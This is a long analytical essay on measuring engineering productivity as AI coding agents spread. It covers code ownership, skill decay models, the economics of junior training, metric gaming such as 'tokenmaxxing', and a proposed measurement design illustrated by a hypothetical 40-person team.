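Having an owner helps most clearly in an emergency. One article in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues contrasts "a ten-minute fix when someone understood the system" with "a four-hour forensic investigation when no one does". On those figures, each failure takes an extra three hours and 50 minutes to fix. If Ana saved six hours by not learning how the delivery component works, two failures would more than cancel the saving.

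But those figures are one writer's illustration, not measured repair times. DORA's 2025 survey linked heavier AI use with less stable delivery, but this does not show whether poor understanding was the cause. Better evidence would come from comparing repair times for similar failures in components that somebody on the team could explain and components that nobody could.

In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, developers who were new to the code changed AI-assisted code about as quickly as other code. The experiment also does not show how much time a team saves when somebody already knows the code.

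Agents may also make owners less important in emergencies, since an agent can search a codebase and suggest a cause in minutes. Someone still has to judge the suggestion and decide what to do until the repair is ready. If the delivery component is rejecting valid addresses, for example, the shop could switch off the address check and risk some lost parcels, or stop taking orders. An engineer who knows why the check exists can make that decision much faster.

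Code review also traditionally relies on an author who has thought about the change and can answer questions about it. If Ana has only skimmed the agent's work, her reviewer may be the first person to think about it properly. Her team then has at most one careful reader, even if it counts on the author and the reviewer to catch different mistakes.

An owner also remembers why the team made each choice. Suppose the shop's program waits 30 seconds before requesting another price from a courier's system, because the courier blocks customers who send requests too often. The delay looks wasteful to anyone who doesn't know this, including an agent told to make checkout faster. Storey calls a lack of recorded reasons "intent debt". Teams can reduce it by writing down why they made their decisions, which helps both people and agents.

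Written records are useful only if somebody has thought about what they contain. The students studied by Pinto and colleagues had to write a specification for each part of their application before building it. Agents committed 69% of these documents, in one case after a prompt that amounted to "you can write the spec". Students or agents revised only 12% of them after coding started. A manager who saw a folder of specifications would have overestimated how much the students had decided themselves.

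### Rules that make people answer for AI-written code

Some organisations require a person to take responsibility, as Debian and OWASP do with their rules on human review. In the course that Pinto and colleagues studied, each commit had to name the agent and the specification behind it, and students had to commit from their own accounts so that the history showed who had directed the agent.

Students followed the rule unevenly. In the typical project, 69% of commits carried both labels, and in three projects none did. Four projects had only one human committer, although two students had worked on each. One team rewrote its version history to add specifications it had not written at the time, some dated before the project existed. Pinto and colleagues therefore recommend that teachers enforce such rules with software and keep a record outside the project, where neither students nor agents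 can change it.

The law can hold a company responsible for defective software. According to a blog post by Vivian Voss, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, explicitly treats software and AI systems as products. A producer can therefore be liable for damage from a defect without being at fault. Voss adds that a court may presume a defect if the producer cannot show that it followed the required processes. The directive applies to producers, not to the engineer who merged the change. It gives companies a good reason to document who checked what, but it does not specify which person in the company is responsible for the code.

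Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, explains why one name is often not enough. In Camargo's invented example, an AI model adds an expression that divides by zero to a university's enrolment system. The developer approves the change without reading it closely, the program crashes, and a student cannot enrol. An investigator would have to ask several questions:

1. Who produced the faulty expression?
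2. Who should have caught it?
3. Who must get the system working again?
4. Who owed the student a working service?

The answer to the first question is the model. The answer to the second includes the developer and the people who designed the testing and release process. The answer to the third may be whoever is on call, and the answer to the fourth is the university. A rule that makes the developer responsible for everything would hide a weak testing process. Camargo cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this danger, the "moral crumple zone", in which a nearby person is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

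Making someone responsible for code is useful even when that person does not understand it. Colleagues know whom to call, and the responsible person can stop a release or restore the previous version, which often ends a failure before anyone has found the cause. Engineers who expect to answer for failures may also read code more carefully before merging it.

That incentive works only if she has time to act on it. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* (2026), a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, accepts that engineers can fully own AI-written code they have reviewed carefully, but argues that pressure to ship quickly destroys ownership by turning review into a formality. A signature alone is also poor evidence that the signer knows the code, because participants in the experiment by Seo and colleagues accepted accountability just as readily when the AI had written everything.

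A stricter kind of rule tests whether someone understands the code before it goes live. Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues call for such "comprehension gates". A team might require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before deploying it. It might ask the author to explain how the change can fail and why she chose that approach, or configure the agent to quiz her and block the commit until she can answer.

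Such gates take some of the time that AI saves, so applying them equally to everything makes little sense. Some practitioners would concentrate human ownership on payments, authentication, data deletion and database changes, and accept a shallower understanding of prototypes that the team will soon throw away. The shop could require a full explanation of its payment code but only a quick check of an internal report. Gates have not yet been shown to improve repairs or reduce failures, and a tired engineer could learn to pass an agent's quiz as mechanically as she now approves its code.

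## Whether expertise and ownership belong in the definition of productivity

Engineers can understand their code less well, and perhaps lose skill, while every short-term indicator improves. Whether this makes them less productive depends partly on how people define productivity. The definition matters in practice because a company that rewards productivity will get more of whatever its definition includes.

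Suppose Ana merges an agent's work on the online shop's delivery component after reading a third of it, then spends a week learning how the rest behaves. She ships two fewer features that quarter. We could record her week in at least four ways.

| Position on expertise and ownership | How a company would record Ana's week |
|---|---|
| They are part of productivity | One score, lower for the features and higher for the knowledge |
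| They are assets to report beside productivity | Productivity down by two features, with a separate line for what the team now knows |
| They matter only if they predict later output | Down by two features, unless later data show that the team repairs the component faster |
| They matter less and less, because AI will supply the skill | Down by two features, for knowledge that soon won't be needed |

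### Counting them as productivity

Chen and colleagues list expertise and ownership among their six factors, alongside the speed of completing tasks. The best argument for including them is that an engineer's output over several years depends heavily on what she knows, so a definition limited to one quarter covers only part of what her employer gets from her. Including expertise also prevents a manager whose bonus depends on productivity from earning more by running down the team's skills.

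The main objection is double counting. If Ana's week helps the team ship three extra features in the autumn, a company that scores her knowledge in the spring and the features in the autumn counts one benefit twice. Government statisticians face a similar problem with machines, because they count a new machine as output in the year a factory builds it and also count the goods it later makes. To get a net figure, they subtract depreciation, the value the machine loses each year. A company could do the same with skill, but it would have to know how fast skill loses value.

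The evidence is also mostly self-reported. Chen and colleagues suggest survey questions, such as whether developers still understand a codebase deeply when AI has written much of it. But engineers can't report gaps in their understanding that they haven't noticed, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Combining such answers with feature counts produces a score that looks more precise than it is.

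A wider definition may also not change what people measure. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites a review of 39 studies of AI and productivity, in which about 90% of the studies used at least two of the five SPACE dimensions but only 15% used more than three.

### Reporting them beside productivity

A company could leave expertise and ownership out of the definition of productivity, measuring productivity as output divided by input and reporting changes in the team's knowledge separately. Nothing would be counted twice, because the two measures wouldn't be added together. Company accounts already treat depreciation in a similar way. A courier firm that stops replacing its vans will make the same number of deliveries at a lower cost for a few years, but the problem is visible in its accounts because they include depreciation as well as revenue.

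*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) illustrates why the second line might be worth having. It simulates a firm with junior and senior staff as AI takes over a growing share of the tasks. The firm loses no output until 2032, then 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Its capacity to do the work that AI does not cover falls much sooner, 41% by 2035 and 79% by 2050. These dates are not reliable forecasts because they depend on how quickly AI companies absorb experts' knowledge, which Catrinescu had to assume.

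The second line is hard to value. Catrinescu prices skill at what it cost to develop in one expert, but cost is a poor guide to worth because a skill that took years to learn may no longer be needed. Companies also don't own what their employees know, which is why accountants generally leave it off the balance sheet. The second line is also easy to ignore beside the headline figure, especially if bonuses depend only on the headline figure.

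### Counting them only if they predict output

A stricter view is that expertise and ownership matter to a company only through their effect on what it later produces. On this view, a manager who wants to track them should show that teams with more of them later ship more or recover faster from failures. This requirement would stop companies from collecting survey scores that predict nothing. It suits ownership well, because companies could use repair records to check whether people fix code sooner when they wrote it themselves.

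The benefits of expertise and ownership may be rare and late, which makes them hard to measure. If a component fails badly once every four years on average, there is about a 60% chance that two years of records contain no such failure. Those records would show no benefit from having somebody who understands the component. Older data may also be misleading because they come from a time when the person who made most of the changes to a component usually understood it.

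This view also leaves out benefits to anyone other than the employer. An engineer who learns a new technology can use that knowledge in her next job, so it may be very valuable to her even if it never raises her current employer's output.

### Expecting AI to supply the skill

Most programmers no longer write low-level processor code because compilers do it for them, and nobody counts this as a loss of productivity. The manager at BNY Mellon who compared some coding skills to handwriting made the same kind of argument. The pace of improvement in AI supports this argument. In METR's pilot, a newer model made people 1.8 times as fast as an older one did on the same task, a gain large enough to hide a considerable loss of skill.

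However, the argument is a forecast, and a company that gives up skills it turns out to need may take years to rebuild them, whereas keeping unneeded skills would only slow it down somewhat.

AI's skill also came partly from people's recorded work. Programmers asked more than 200,000 new questions a month on Stack Overflow at its peak in 2014, and about 1,400 in July 2026, according to figures that Catrinescu collected. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns from what workers do. Each worker who relies on AI slightly degrades the data it learns from, but the harm falls on others, so people use AI more than is good for them collectively. This is a reason for caution but not a decisive one, because the decline at Stack Overflow began before AI assistants existed, and a coding model can also learn by running programs and checking whether they work.

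For a company, reporting expertise and ownership alongside output is the most workable of the four approaches. The company doesn't have to guess about future AI or decide how many features a given amount of knowledge is worth. It can then use later output to decide which of the added measures to keep.

### How long a gain lasts

The four positions differ less if skill declines slowly. An invented example shows how much depends on the rate. A team adopts an AI tool and its output rises at once by a fraction g. Its capability then falls by a fraction d each quarter. After T quarters, its output relative to the old level is

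(1 + g)(1 − d)^T

The gain is used up when this equals 1, which happens after

T = ln(1 + g) / [−ln(1 − d)]

If the initial gain g is 30%, T is about five quarters when capability falls by 5% a quarter, and about 26 quarters, or six and a half years, when it falls by 1%. The rate of decline affects T more than the size of the initial gain does. At a 5% decline, doubling g to 60% only lengthens T from five quarters to nine.

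Tools also improve. If these improvements raise output by a further fraction i each quarter, the gain never disappears as long as (1 + i)(1 − d) is at least 1.

| Capability lost per quarter | Tools stay the same | Tools add 3% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Gain lasts about 5 quarters | About 12 quarters |
| 1% | About 26 quarters | Never used up |

Nobody has measured d for working engineers. In the Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found adenomas 21% less often in the three months after AI arrived than in the three months before. That single drop does not show that the same share disappears every quarter, so it does not give a value for d. If d were 21% a quarter, a 30% gain would be gone in little more than three months.

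The most recent evidence is self-reported and mixed. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked developers to rate 26 aspects of programming with and without AI. They reported practically no difference in finding and fixing bugs or in solving hard problems independently, although the result for hard problems only just met the statistical test for "no difference". They also reported that with AI they used a debugger less, had less control over the design of their code, and lost track more often of what the code was supposed to do. If these answers are right, developers' understanding of their code is declining before their ability to debug and solve problems, but the survey did not test their skill.

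A constant d is also unrealistic, because skill probably levels off instead of falling towards zero. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model this. In their simplest case, an engineer's output is

S + αu − γu²

Here S is her skill, u is the share of her work she does with AI, α is how much AI adds regardless of who uses it, and γ makes each further use of AI less valuable. Her skill moves towards its maximum multiplied by (1 − u), so someone who does half her work with AI ends up with half her maximum skill.

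The person who decides how much AI to use weighs output now against output later, and a higher discount rate gives later output less weight. The table uses the values in Caosun and Aral's charts, where maximum skill and γ both equal 1 and skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3. It also sets α to 1.

| | Discount rate of 10% | Discount rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 12.5% | 25% |
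| Output at first, compared with no AI | +11% | +19% |
| Output once skill has settled | −2% | −6% |

The impatient manager looks better at first but leaves the team worse off. Even the patient manager accepts a small permanent loss, because the gains come first. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where the decision-maker and the worker have different interests, for instance because the manager will have left by the time the team is worse off.

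A stronger tool changes the result. If α is 1.5 and the discount rate is 10%, the engineer does 37.5% of her work with AI and loses 37.5% of her skill, yet she still produces about 5% more in the long run than she would without AI. So in this model, skill does matter less as AI improves, once the tool is good enough. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, also find that more AI help can lower long-run productivity through lost skill, depending on how strongly the help affects productivity and skill. Both models are theoretical and show which quantities to measure, but not their values.

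### Ability with the tool and without it

The value of d also depends on which ability falls. An engineer could get 5% worse each quarter at working alone while getting better at working with an agent.

Now that agents are in common use, what engineers can do with AI tools is the right standard for most of their work. If the shop needs a new customer complaint form, it makes no difference whether Ana could have coded it without AI.

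The best evidence for this standard is the survey that Choudhuri published in October 2026. In August, the researchers asked 4,000 Microsoft developers whether AI let them do anything at work that they could not do before, and analysed 331 answers.

- In 45%, developers described doing familiar work faster.
- In 36.9%, they described work that had been out of reach, either because they lacked the skill or capacity or because it had never been worth the effort. One could now do front-end work after never having had time to learn React, a popular library for building interfaces.
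- In 12.4%, they described work that exists only because of AI, such as directing agents or writing the standards that agents must meet.

The remaining answers named no particular task.

A test of what these developers can do alone would miss the second group of gains. But these gains are easy to overstate. One developer spent an hour using AI to write a script that did 80 hours of manual updates. Writing it without AI would have taken about 30 hours, which the developer did not think worthwhile. The updates were therefore worth less than 30 hours of other work, by the same reasoning as for the dashboards in METR's analysis.

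The survey asked about new abilities but not lost ones, and fewer than 9% of those invited replied. Every respondent said AI helped with their work at least a little. The survey is good evidence that such gains exist, but not of how common they are across the profession.

Engineers' ability to work without AI matters when the AI is unavailable, when it cannot find a fault, and when somebody has to judge its work. The first reason is the weakest, because engineers can often wait until the AI is available again.

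Faults that the AI cannot find take up a disproportionate share of an engineer's time. Suppose an agent handles 95 of the shop's next 100 changes and Ana spends 15 minutes on each, or about three working days. The other five take her a day each, so they account for most of her time. If her ability to work without the AI falls by 20%, those five take 25% longer, and the whole job grows from eight days to just over nine.

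*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) distinguishes an AI system's capability, meaning how good its work is when it functions, from its reliability, meaning how often it functions. The difference matters for any forecast that AI will make skill unnecessary, because higher reliability means that people have to step in less often but also get less practice at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

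In another part of their model, Aouad and colleagues show that better AI can lower output when it improves only in capability. In an invented example, a finished bug fix is worth ten points. Nine in ten of an agent's fixes are correct but rough and worth eight points, and the rest are wrong and worth nothing. Ana can bring any fix up to ten points by reviewing it, which takes her two points of effort. Reviewing adds 2.8 points on average, so she does it, and the average fix is worth ten.

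A new model then raises the value of a good fix to 9.5 points but still gets one fix in ten wrong. Reviewing now adds only 1.45 points per fix, so Ana stops reviewing, and the average value of a fix falls to 8.55. Her decision is sensible for her, given the effort reviewing takes, but her employer gets worse software even though the tool has improved.

Engineers need their own knowledge to judge an agent's work, but they don't necessarily need to be able to write the same code quickly by hand. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes an experiment in which consultants' results were about 19 percentage points worse with AI on a task it could not solve, because they accepted its confident answers. Typing faster might not have prevented this mistake. One developer in the Microsoft survey worried about missing more of the AI's mistakes as their own knowledge of the field went out of date.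 Choudhuri uses the term "hollow orchestrator" for an engineer who approves work she can no longer follow. Judging her by her skill with the tool is misleading, because the work she and the agent produce together looks good until the agent is wrong.

### Who pays for skill

People disagree about the definition partly because they disagree about whose productivity is at stake. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker distinguished general skills, which are useful to any employer, from skills that are useful only at one firm. Suppose a company spends $30,000 on training that makes a junior engineer worth $40,000 a year more to any employer. Once she is trained, competitors will offer her that much more, and the company must match them or lose her. Either way it never recovers the $30,000, so it will not provide the training unless she bears the cost, usually by accepting lower wages while she learns.

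Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, whom Singh and colleagues cite, showed that firms in real labour markets will pay for some general training when it raises productivity more than wages. If the engineer becomes worth $40,000 more but can get only $25,000 more elsewhere, the shop can keep part of the $15,000 difference.

Juniors' routine work has also paid for their training. In *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano writes that a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a new lawyer's contract reviews. AI can now do much of that work, as well as much of the small bug fixing that used to cover the cost of training junior engineers.

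Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when such careers survive. They divide what a fully trained person produces by what a novice who can only just outperform AI produces. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if an agent alone does work worth $100,000 a year and a trained engineer with AI does work worth $300,000, the ratio is 3 and the career survives.

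A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. In this version, an expert keeps everything a trainee produces, and the trainee can leave at any time with what she has learned.

1. A fully trained person produces X a year, and both people discount the future at a rate r. A trainee with t years left will stay only if she could not yet produce more than Xe^(−rt) on her own.
2. The expert therefore teaches her just fast enough to keep her at that limit. Over an apprenticeship of T years, the expert's profit in today's money is TXe^(−rT).
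3. This is largest when T = 1/r, and the trainee then starts with a skill of X/e, about 37% of the full level.
4. If AI can do only work below X/e, it competes with nothing she would have sold, and the apprenticeship continues unchanged. If AI can do more, the expert has to start her at a higher level, which leaves less to teach and shortens the training.

At a discount rate of 10%, the apprenticeship lasts ten years, which fits Garicano's remark that apprenticeships can look inefficiently long and badly paid. Below the threshold, the expert's profit falls gradually. In this version, if X stays the same and work above AI's level keeps its full price, a ratio of 2 reduces that profit by only about 6%, while a ratio of 1.2 reduces it by almost 60%. AI can also raise X by making trained people more productive, and Rayo describes the outcome in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered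 Species?* (2026) as a race between the two effects.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that skill can suffer even if companies hire as many juniors as before. Suppose a company's best engineer used to work with five juniors and, with AI, needs only three. The other two find jobs with weaker engineers, learn less, and later teach less to their own juniors. Output rises immediately but then grows more slowly. But if AI also saves her enough supervision time to run two projects with three juniors each, six people learn from her instead of five, and growth speeds up.

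The employment data are consistent with fewer openings for juniors, but the cause is uncertain. Catrinescu cites payroll research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its late-2022 peak by September 2025. There was no comparable fall among experienced workers in the same occupations. The European Central Bank attributes most of the job-market weakness among young workers in the euro area to the economic cycle. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, report that the decline in exposed occupations began before the release of the AI tools usually blamed for it.

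If juniors are missing out on practice, no single company has much reason to act. Brookings calls this a coordination failure, in which every firm counts on hiring experienced people trained by other firms. Governments can share the cost, as Singapore does by refunding up to 90% of wages for certified training. Competition for staff may also help. Singh and colleagues find that firms that cannot outbid each other on pay may compete by offering jobs that build skill. In their model, however, this favours workers already close to AI's level over the least skilled, who need the practice most.

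Ownership is different because knowing how the shop's delivery component behaves is worth little to other employers. Becker's reasoning implies that the firm and the engineer will share the cost of such knowledge, since neither can use it without the other. A company therefore has a selfish reason to pay for Ana's week, even if it won't pay for its engineers to learn a new programming language.

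## Choosing the indicators and reading them over time

To find out whether Ana's week on the delivery component was worth paying for, her employer has to measure more than the features she ships. The table lists eight indicators, and its last column shows how well the evidence links each one to something a company wants, such as working software that stays easy to change.

| Indicator | How to measure it | How soon it moves | How people can game it | How well validated |
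|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | Assign comparable tasks at random to the new tool or the usual one, and time them until reviewers accept the result | Days | Choose easy tasks; stop the clock before the corrections | Good for small, fixed tasks; developers' own estimates are unreliable |
| Pull requests | Count merged changes | Days to weeks | Split one change into several | Accurate as a count, weak as a guide to finished work |
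| Releases | Count the versions that reach users | Months | Publish smaller versions more often | Closer to customers, but many releases attract little use |
| Review effort | Record reviewers' hours and rounds per change | Weeks | Approve without reading | A fall can mean better tools or careless reading |
| Rework | Count merged changes that someone corrects or reverts within 90 days | Three months after merging | Wait until day 91; label a correction as a new feature | Weak, because people also edit code that is useful |
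| Maintainability | Time an engineer who did not write the code while she makes a standard change | Months to years | Add tidy files to raise an automatic score | A timed change is direct, but times vary widely; automatic scores have a mixed record |
| Technical expertise | Set supervised exercises without AI, with new problems each time | Probably months to years | Rehearse; use AI in secret | Good in trials of learning, untested on working engineers over years |
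| Ownership | Ask authors to explain a random sample of their merged changes | Weeks | Memorise a summary that an agent wrote | One experiment found a small loss with AI; the link to repair times is untested |

The ownership row covers only understanding. A company also needs a current list of who is responsible for each component, which takes almost no effort to keep.

The indicators that change fastest are also the easiest to collect and to inflate. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces an October memo to staff in which Amazon's engineering leaders say they believe it is best to measure long-term outcomes, but that these arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends. Amazon has therefore sometimes counted AI usage and code changes, which the leaders call "deeply flawed" measures.

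### When a measure becomes a target

A count is informative only while people have no reason to raise it for its own sake. Suppose two engineers each use about 10 million tokens per feature. One ships four features in a month and the other ships two, so their token counts, 40 million and 20 million, rank them correctly. The company then publishes a ranking by token count. The second engineer leaves an agent running all weekend on a program nobody wants, uses another 60 million tokens, and moves to the top with 80 million. The ranking is now wrong, and the company has paid for the extra tokens.

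Engineers use the word "tokenmaxxing" for raising one's AI usage because the company counts it. In the DORA article *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, Conaway (2026) treats it as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

The best-known case was at Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard that tracked the tokens used by more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Employees used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That would cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, or about $300 million at the $5 per million tokens that Munis uses to price the top user's consumption. Meta probably pays less than the public price. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that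 people near the top were producing throwaway work, and that careless AI-generated code had caused some outages. The leaderboard came down in April, within two days of the first press report. Meta says the employee chose to remove it, while Gergely says Meta removed it.

Gergely also describes schemes at Microsoft, Salesforce and Shopify, and *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) describes one at Amazon.

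| Company | What it counted | What staff did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Activity on Kiro, its AI developer platform, in an unofficial ranking called Kirorank | Set agents to work on unnecessary tasks | Amazon withdrew the ranking |
| Microsoft | Tokens per person and the share of code written by AI | Asked AI for answers already in the documentation; prototyped features they meant to throw away | Microsoft set new limits on token use |
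| Salesforce | Spending per person, with an expected minimum of $170 a month | Looked up colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average | Salesforce introduced "agentic work units", which count completed work |
| Shopify | Tokens, with praise for the heaviest users who did good work | Gergely reports no gaming | Shopify renamed the leaderboard a usage dashboard and cuts off sudden spikes in spending |

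Amazon scrapped Kirorank in May (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*), and Microsoft's limits followed in August (Moore, 2026, *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'*). Gergely's account of gaming at Microsoft comes from one engineer there, so it shows how people inflate a count but not how many do.

That engineer was new to the company, worried about job security, and wanted to avoid appearing to use too little AI, but had no interest in topping the leaderboard. A company can therefore create a target without offering a prize, by letting staff think a low number will count against them.

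Counting usage has some benefits. Conaway notes that about 30% of developers in DORA's survey trusted AI output little or not at all, and a leaderboard may persuade some of them to try the tools. It can also identify skilled users who could teach their colleagues. Shopify's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the biggest spenders what they are building, which would probably reveal any tokenmaxxing.

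Amazon has kept its usage measures. Tilo reports a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and an engineer could count towards it by asking one question a week. According to the October memo, usage measures still correlate well with the results that matter. The memo gives no figures, and the correlation has several possible explanations. Teams that were already delivering more may have taken up AI sooner, and if "results" include code changes, AI inflates both the usage measures and the results.

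The memo advises managers to look at people at the 10th percentile of AI use, to learn why they use it so little, and at the 90th, to check that heavy use is producing more. It also tells engineers that if their work gains nothing from current AI tools, that is "a finding, not a failing". This is a reasonable way to use a flawed measure. But engineers who expect a conversation about being in the bottom tenth have the same motive to raise their numbers as the Microsoft engineer, unless they believe the promise. Tilo notes that the memo leaves open whether these measures affect performance reviews or promotions.

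*Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were instead capping staff use of AI. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reports that costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, said clients' token costs were doubling almost every other month. In her example, $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers comes to $4 million a month.

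Usage caps control spending on AI tools, but low usage is no better than high usage as a measure of productivity, because usage is an input. An engineer near her cap may take an afternoon to do a job that an agent could do in minutes, and her low spending will look good.

### A workable design

A company can combine six steps. Researchers or companies have tried each one in some form, but there seems to be no published trial of all six together. The time estimates below are rough and assume a 40-person team working about 20,800 hours a quarter.

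| Step | What it costs | Who has tried something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Record a baseline | A few days of analysis and one quarter's wait | Most field studies, using old records of code |
| Introduce the tool team by team | If the tool adds 10% to output, having half the teams wait a quarter costs 5% of that quarter's output | Chen and Stratton, using unplanned delays between firms |
| Pair a fast measure with a slow one | A day or two of analysis each quarter | Starburst, a data company that Conaway describes |
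| Set short exercises without AI | Two 45-minute sessions a year for each engineer, or 60 hours, plus preparation | Researchers, in trials with developers and students |
| Ask authors to explain merged changes | Fifteen minutes for two people on each of 160 changes, or 80 hours a quarter | Martin-Lopez and colleagues, with written questions in an experiment |
| Follow up after 6 to 12 months | One more round of exercises and explanations | Vella and Blincoe, using surveys after six months |

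Most companies can no longer measure how productive their engineers were before AI, but they can take a baseline before the next major change of tool and measure its effect. They should also check that they can get the data. Chen and colleagues considered tracking how often BNY Mellon's developers accepted Copilot's suggestions, but could not get reliable figures for all engineers.

Productivity gains are better measured against a baseline than against a forecast. HKU SPACE's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, apparently a copy of an Amazon text, describes six senior engineers who rebuilt the inference engine of Amazon Bedrock, the company's service for running AI models, in 76 days, or about 15 person-months. The original estimate was 30 developers for 12 to 18 months, or 360 to 540 person-months, so the team appears to have needed 24 to 36 times less labour. Much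 of that saving may be real, but nobody tested the estimate by building the engine the old way, and a team of six senior engineers is hardly typical.

A company that introduces an agent team by team should draw lots for the order, since letting teams volunteer would cause the selection effects that affected METR's follow-up trial. It should also assign whole teams. If only some engineers on a team get the agent, their teammates have to review the extra code and produce less themselves, so the comparison makes the agent look better than it is.

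The same Amazon text describes splitting teams in half between old and new ways of working, which is quicker to arrange but has that problem. With four or five teams, either method will detect only large effects.

**The pairing.** A second measure helps only if the easiest way to inflate the first makes the second worse. Pull requests and the rework rate look like a good pair, but they fail this test. Suppose a team merges 100 changes and later corrects 12 of them, a rework rate of 12%. If it splits every change in two and each fault sits in one of the halves, it merges 200 changes and still corrects 12. Pull requests have doubled and the rework rate has fallen to 6%, although the software is identical. Three other pairs are harder to fool:

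- pull requests with finished features;
- time per task with the hours spent correcting that task over the next 90 days;
- review hours with failures after release.

LeadDev recommends tracking review burden, rework and change failure rate alongside any count of activity. Conaway suggests adding rework and the cost per accepted change to DORA's measures, though splitting work into smaller changes would also lower that cost. Starburst ignores token counts and judges its use of AI by DORA's measures, development speed and the time it takes to resolve incidents.

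An exercise without AI might give an engineer 45 minutes to find a fault in an unfamiliar program or choose between two designs. Someone has to supervise it, as shown by a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform by Rismanchian and colleagues, which Fan cites. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the problems that AI could answer, and their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised tests of retention. A company that emailed its engineers a quiz could easily see the same false improvement.

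Some of the exercises should come weeks after any training. In a trial by Barcaui, which Fan's review also covers, 120 people studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

One team is usually too small to show a modest loss of skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of d standard deviations between two rounds of testing, a company needs about

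n = 7.84 × 2(1 − c) / d²

people, where c is the correlation between a person's two scores. If c is 0.7, a team of 40 can detect a drop of about 0.34. Detecting the effects of 0.1 to 0.2 that Fan expects would take between 120 and 470 people. A company should therefore pool the exercises across many teams, and a single team that finds no change has learned little.

**Explanations of merged changes.** Someone outside the team draws a random sample of changes merged in the past two weeks. A colleague asks each author what the change does, how it could fail and why they chose that approach. The author may look at the code but not ask an agent. The score is the share of changes that authors explain satisfactorily. Survey questions like those Chen and colleagues propose take less effort, but they record only what engineers believe they understand.

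Six to 12 months later, the company repeats the exercises and checks whether anyone can still explain the changes it sampled and how long later repairs to them took. By then every team may have the tool, so no comparison group is left. The company can compare teams that have used it for 12 months with teams that have used it for six, which will reveal a slow decline but not a loss in the first few weeks. Some engineers will also have left, and the results will be too favorable if those who left were the ones who had stopped understanding their work.

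### Scores for teams, not for individuals

Individual scores are mostly noise at this scale. With 160 sampled changes a quarter, each of 40 engineers is asked to explain four. Suppose all 40 are equally good and can explain 85% of their changes. About 52% of them will explain all four, while about 11%, or four people, will explain two or fewer and rank at the bottom by chance.

The exercise also depends on honesty. An engineer who can safely say "I don't know why the agent did that" reveals a gap the company can fix. If the answer affects her bonus, she is likely to rehearse one instead. Conaway reports that developers on some leaderboards kept their best prompts from colleagues to protect their position, so ranking people can slow the spread of the skills the company hoped to encourage.

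Company-wide totals can hide changes because they combine teams that do very different work. For example, a rise in rework on an experimental app can cancel out a fall on the payment system. Conaway suggests measuring token use by team, application or type of task, and the same breakdowns suit most of the eight indicators.

A manager whose bonus depends on team scores could also steer her colleagues towards easy changes or gentle questions, so somebody outside the team should draw the sample and, where possible, ask the questions.

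### A 40-person team over four quarters

In a hypothetical example, a team of 40 engineers records baseline measurements and then adopts a coding agent. Other teams in the company are due to get it two quarters later.

| Indicator | Baseline | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 1,000 | 1,450 | 1,550 | 1,600 | 1,600 | +60% |
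| Releases | 20 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 22 | +10% |
| Review hours per change | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.35 | +35% |
| Changes reworked within 90 days | 12% | 13% | 15% | 17% | 18% | +6 points |
| Changes that authors could explain | 85% | 83% | 78% | 73% | 70% | −15 points |

The rework figure for the fourth quarter arrives three months after the others, because the last changes need 90 days to show their faults.

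A manager who saw only one row could reach any of five conclusions:

- From pull requests, she would conclude that the team is 60% more productive.
- From releases, she might conclude that the agent has done almost nothing, since two extra releases a quarter could be ordinary variation.
- From review hours, she would think that reviewers are struggling, although the same rise would appear if they had become more careful.
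- From rework, she would infer that the code is getting worse, although a team that tests ideas on customers also revises a lot of recent work.
- From the explanations, she would worry that engineers no longer understand their code, although larger changes are harder to explain at any level of skill.

Reviewers spent 1,000 hours in the baseline quarter and 2,160 (1,600 × 1.35) in the last one. The extra 1,160 hours equal the work of just over two full-time engineers for a quarter. She shouldn't subtract those hours from the gain in releases, because the same 40 people did the extra reviewing and still published two more releases.

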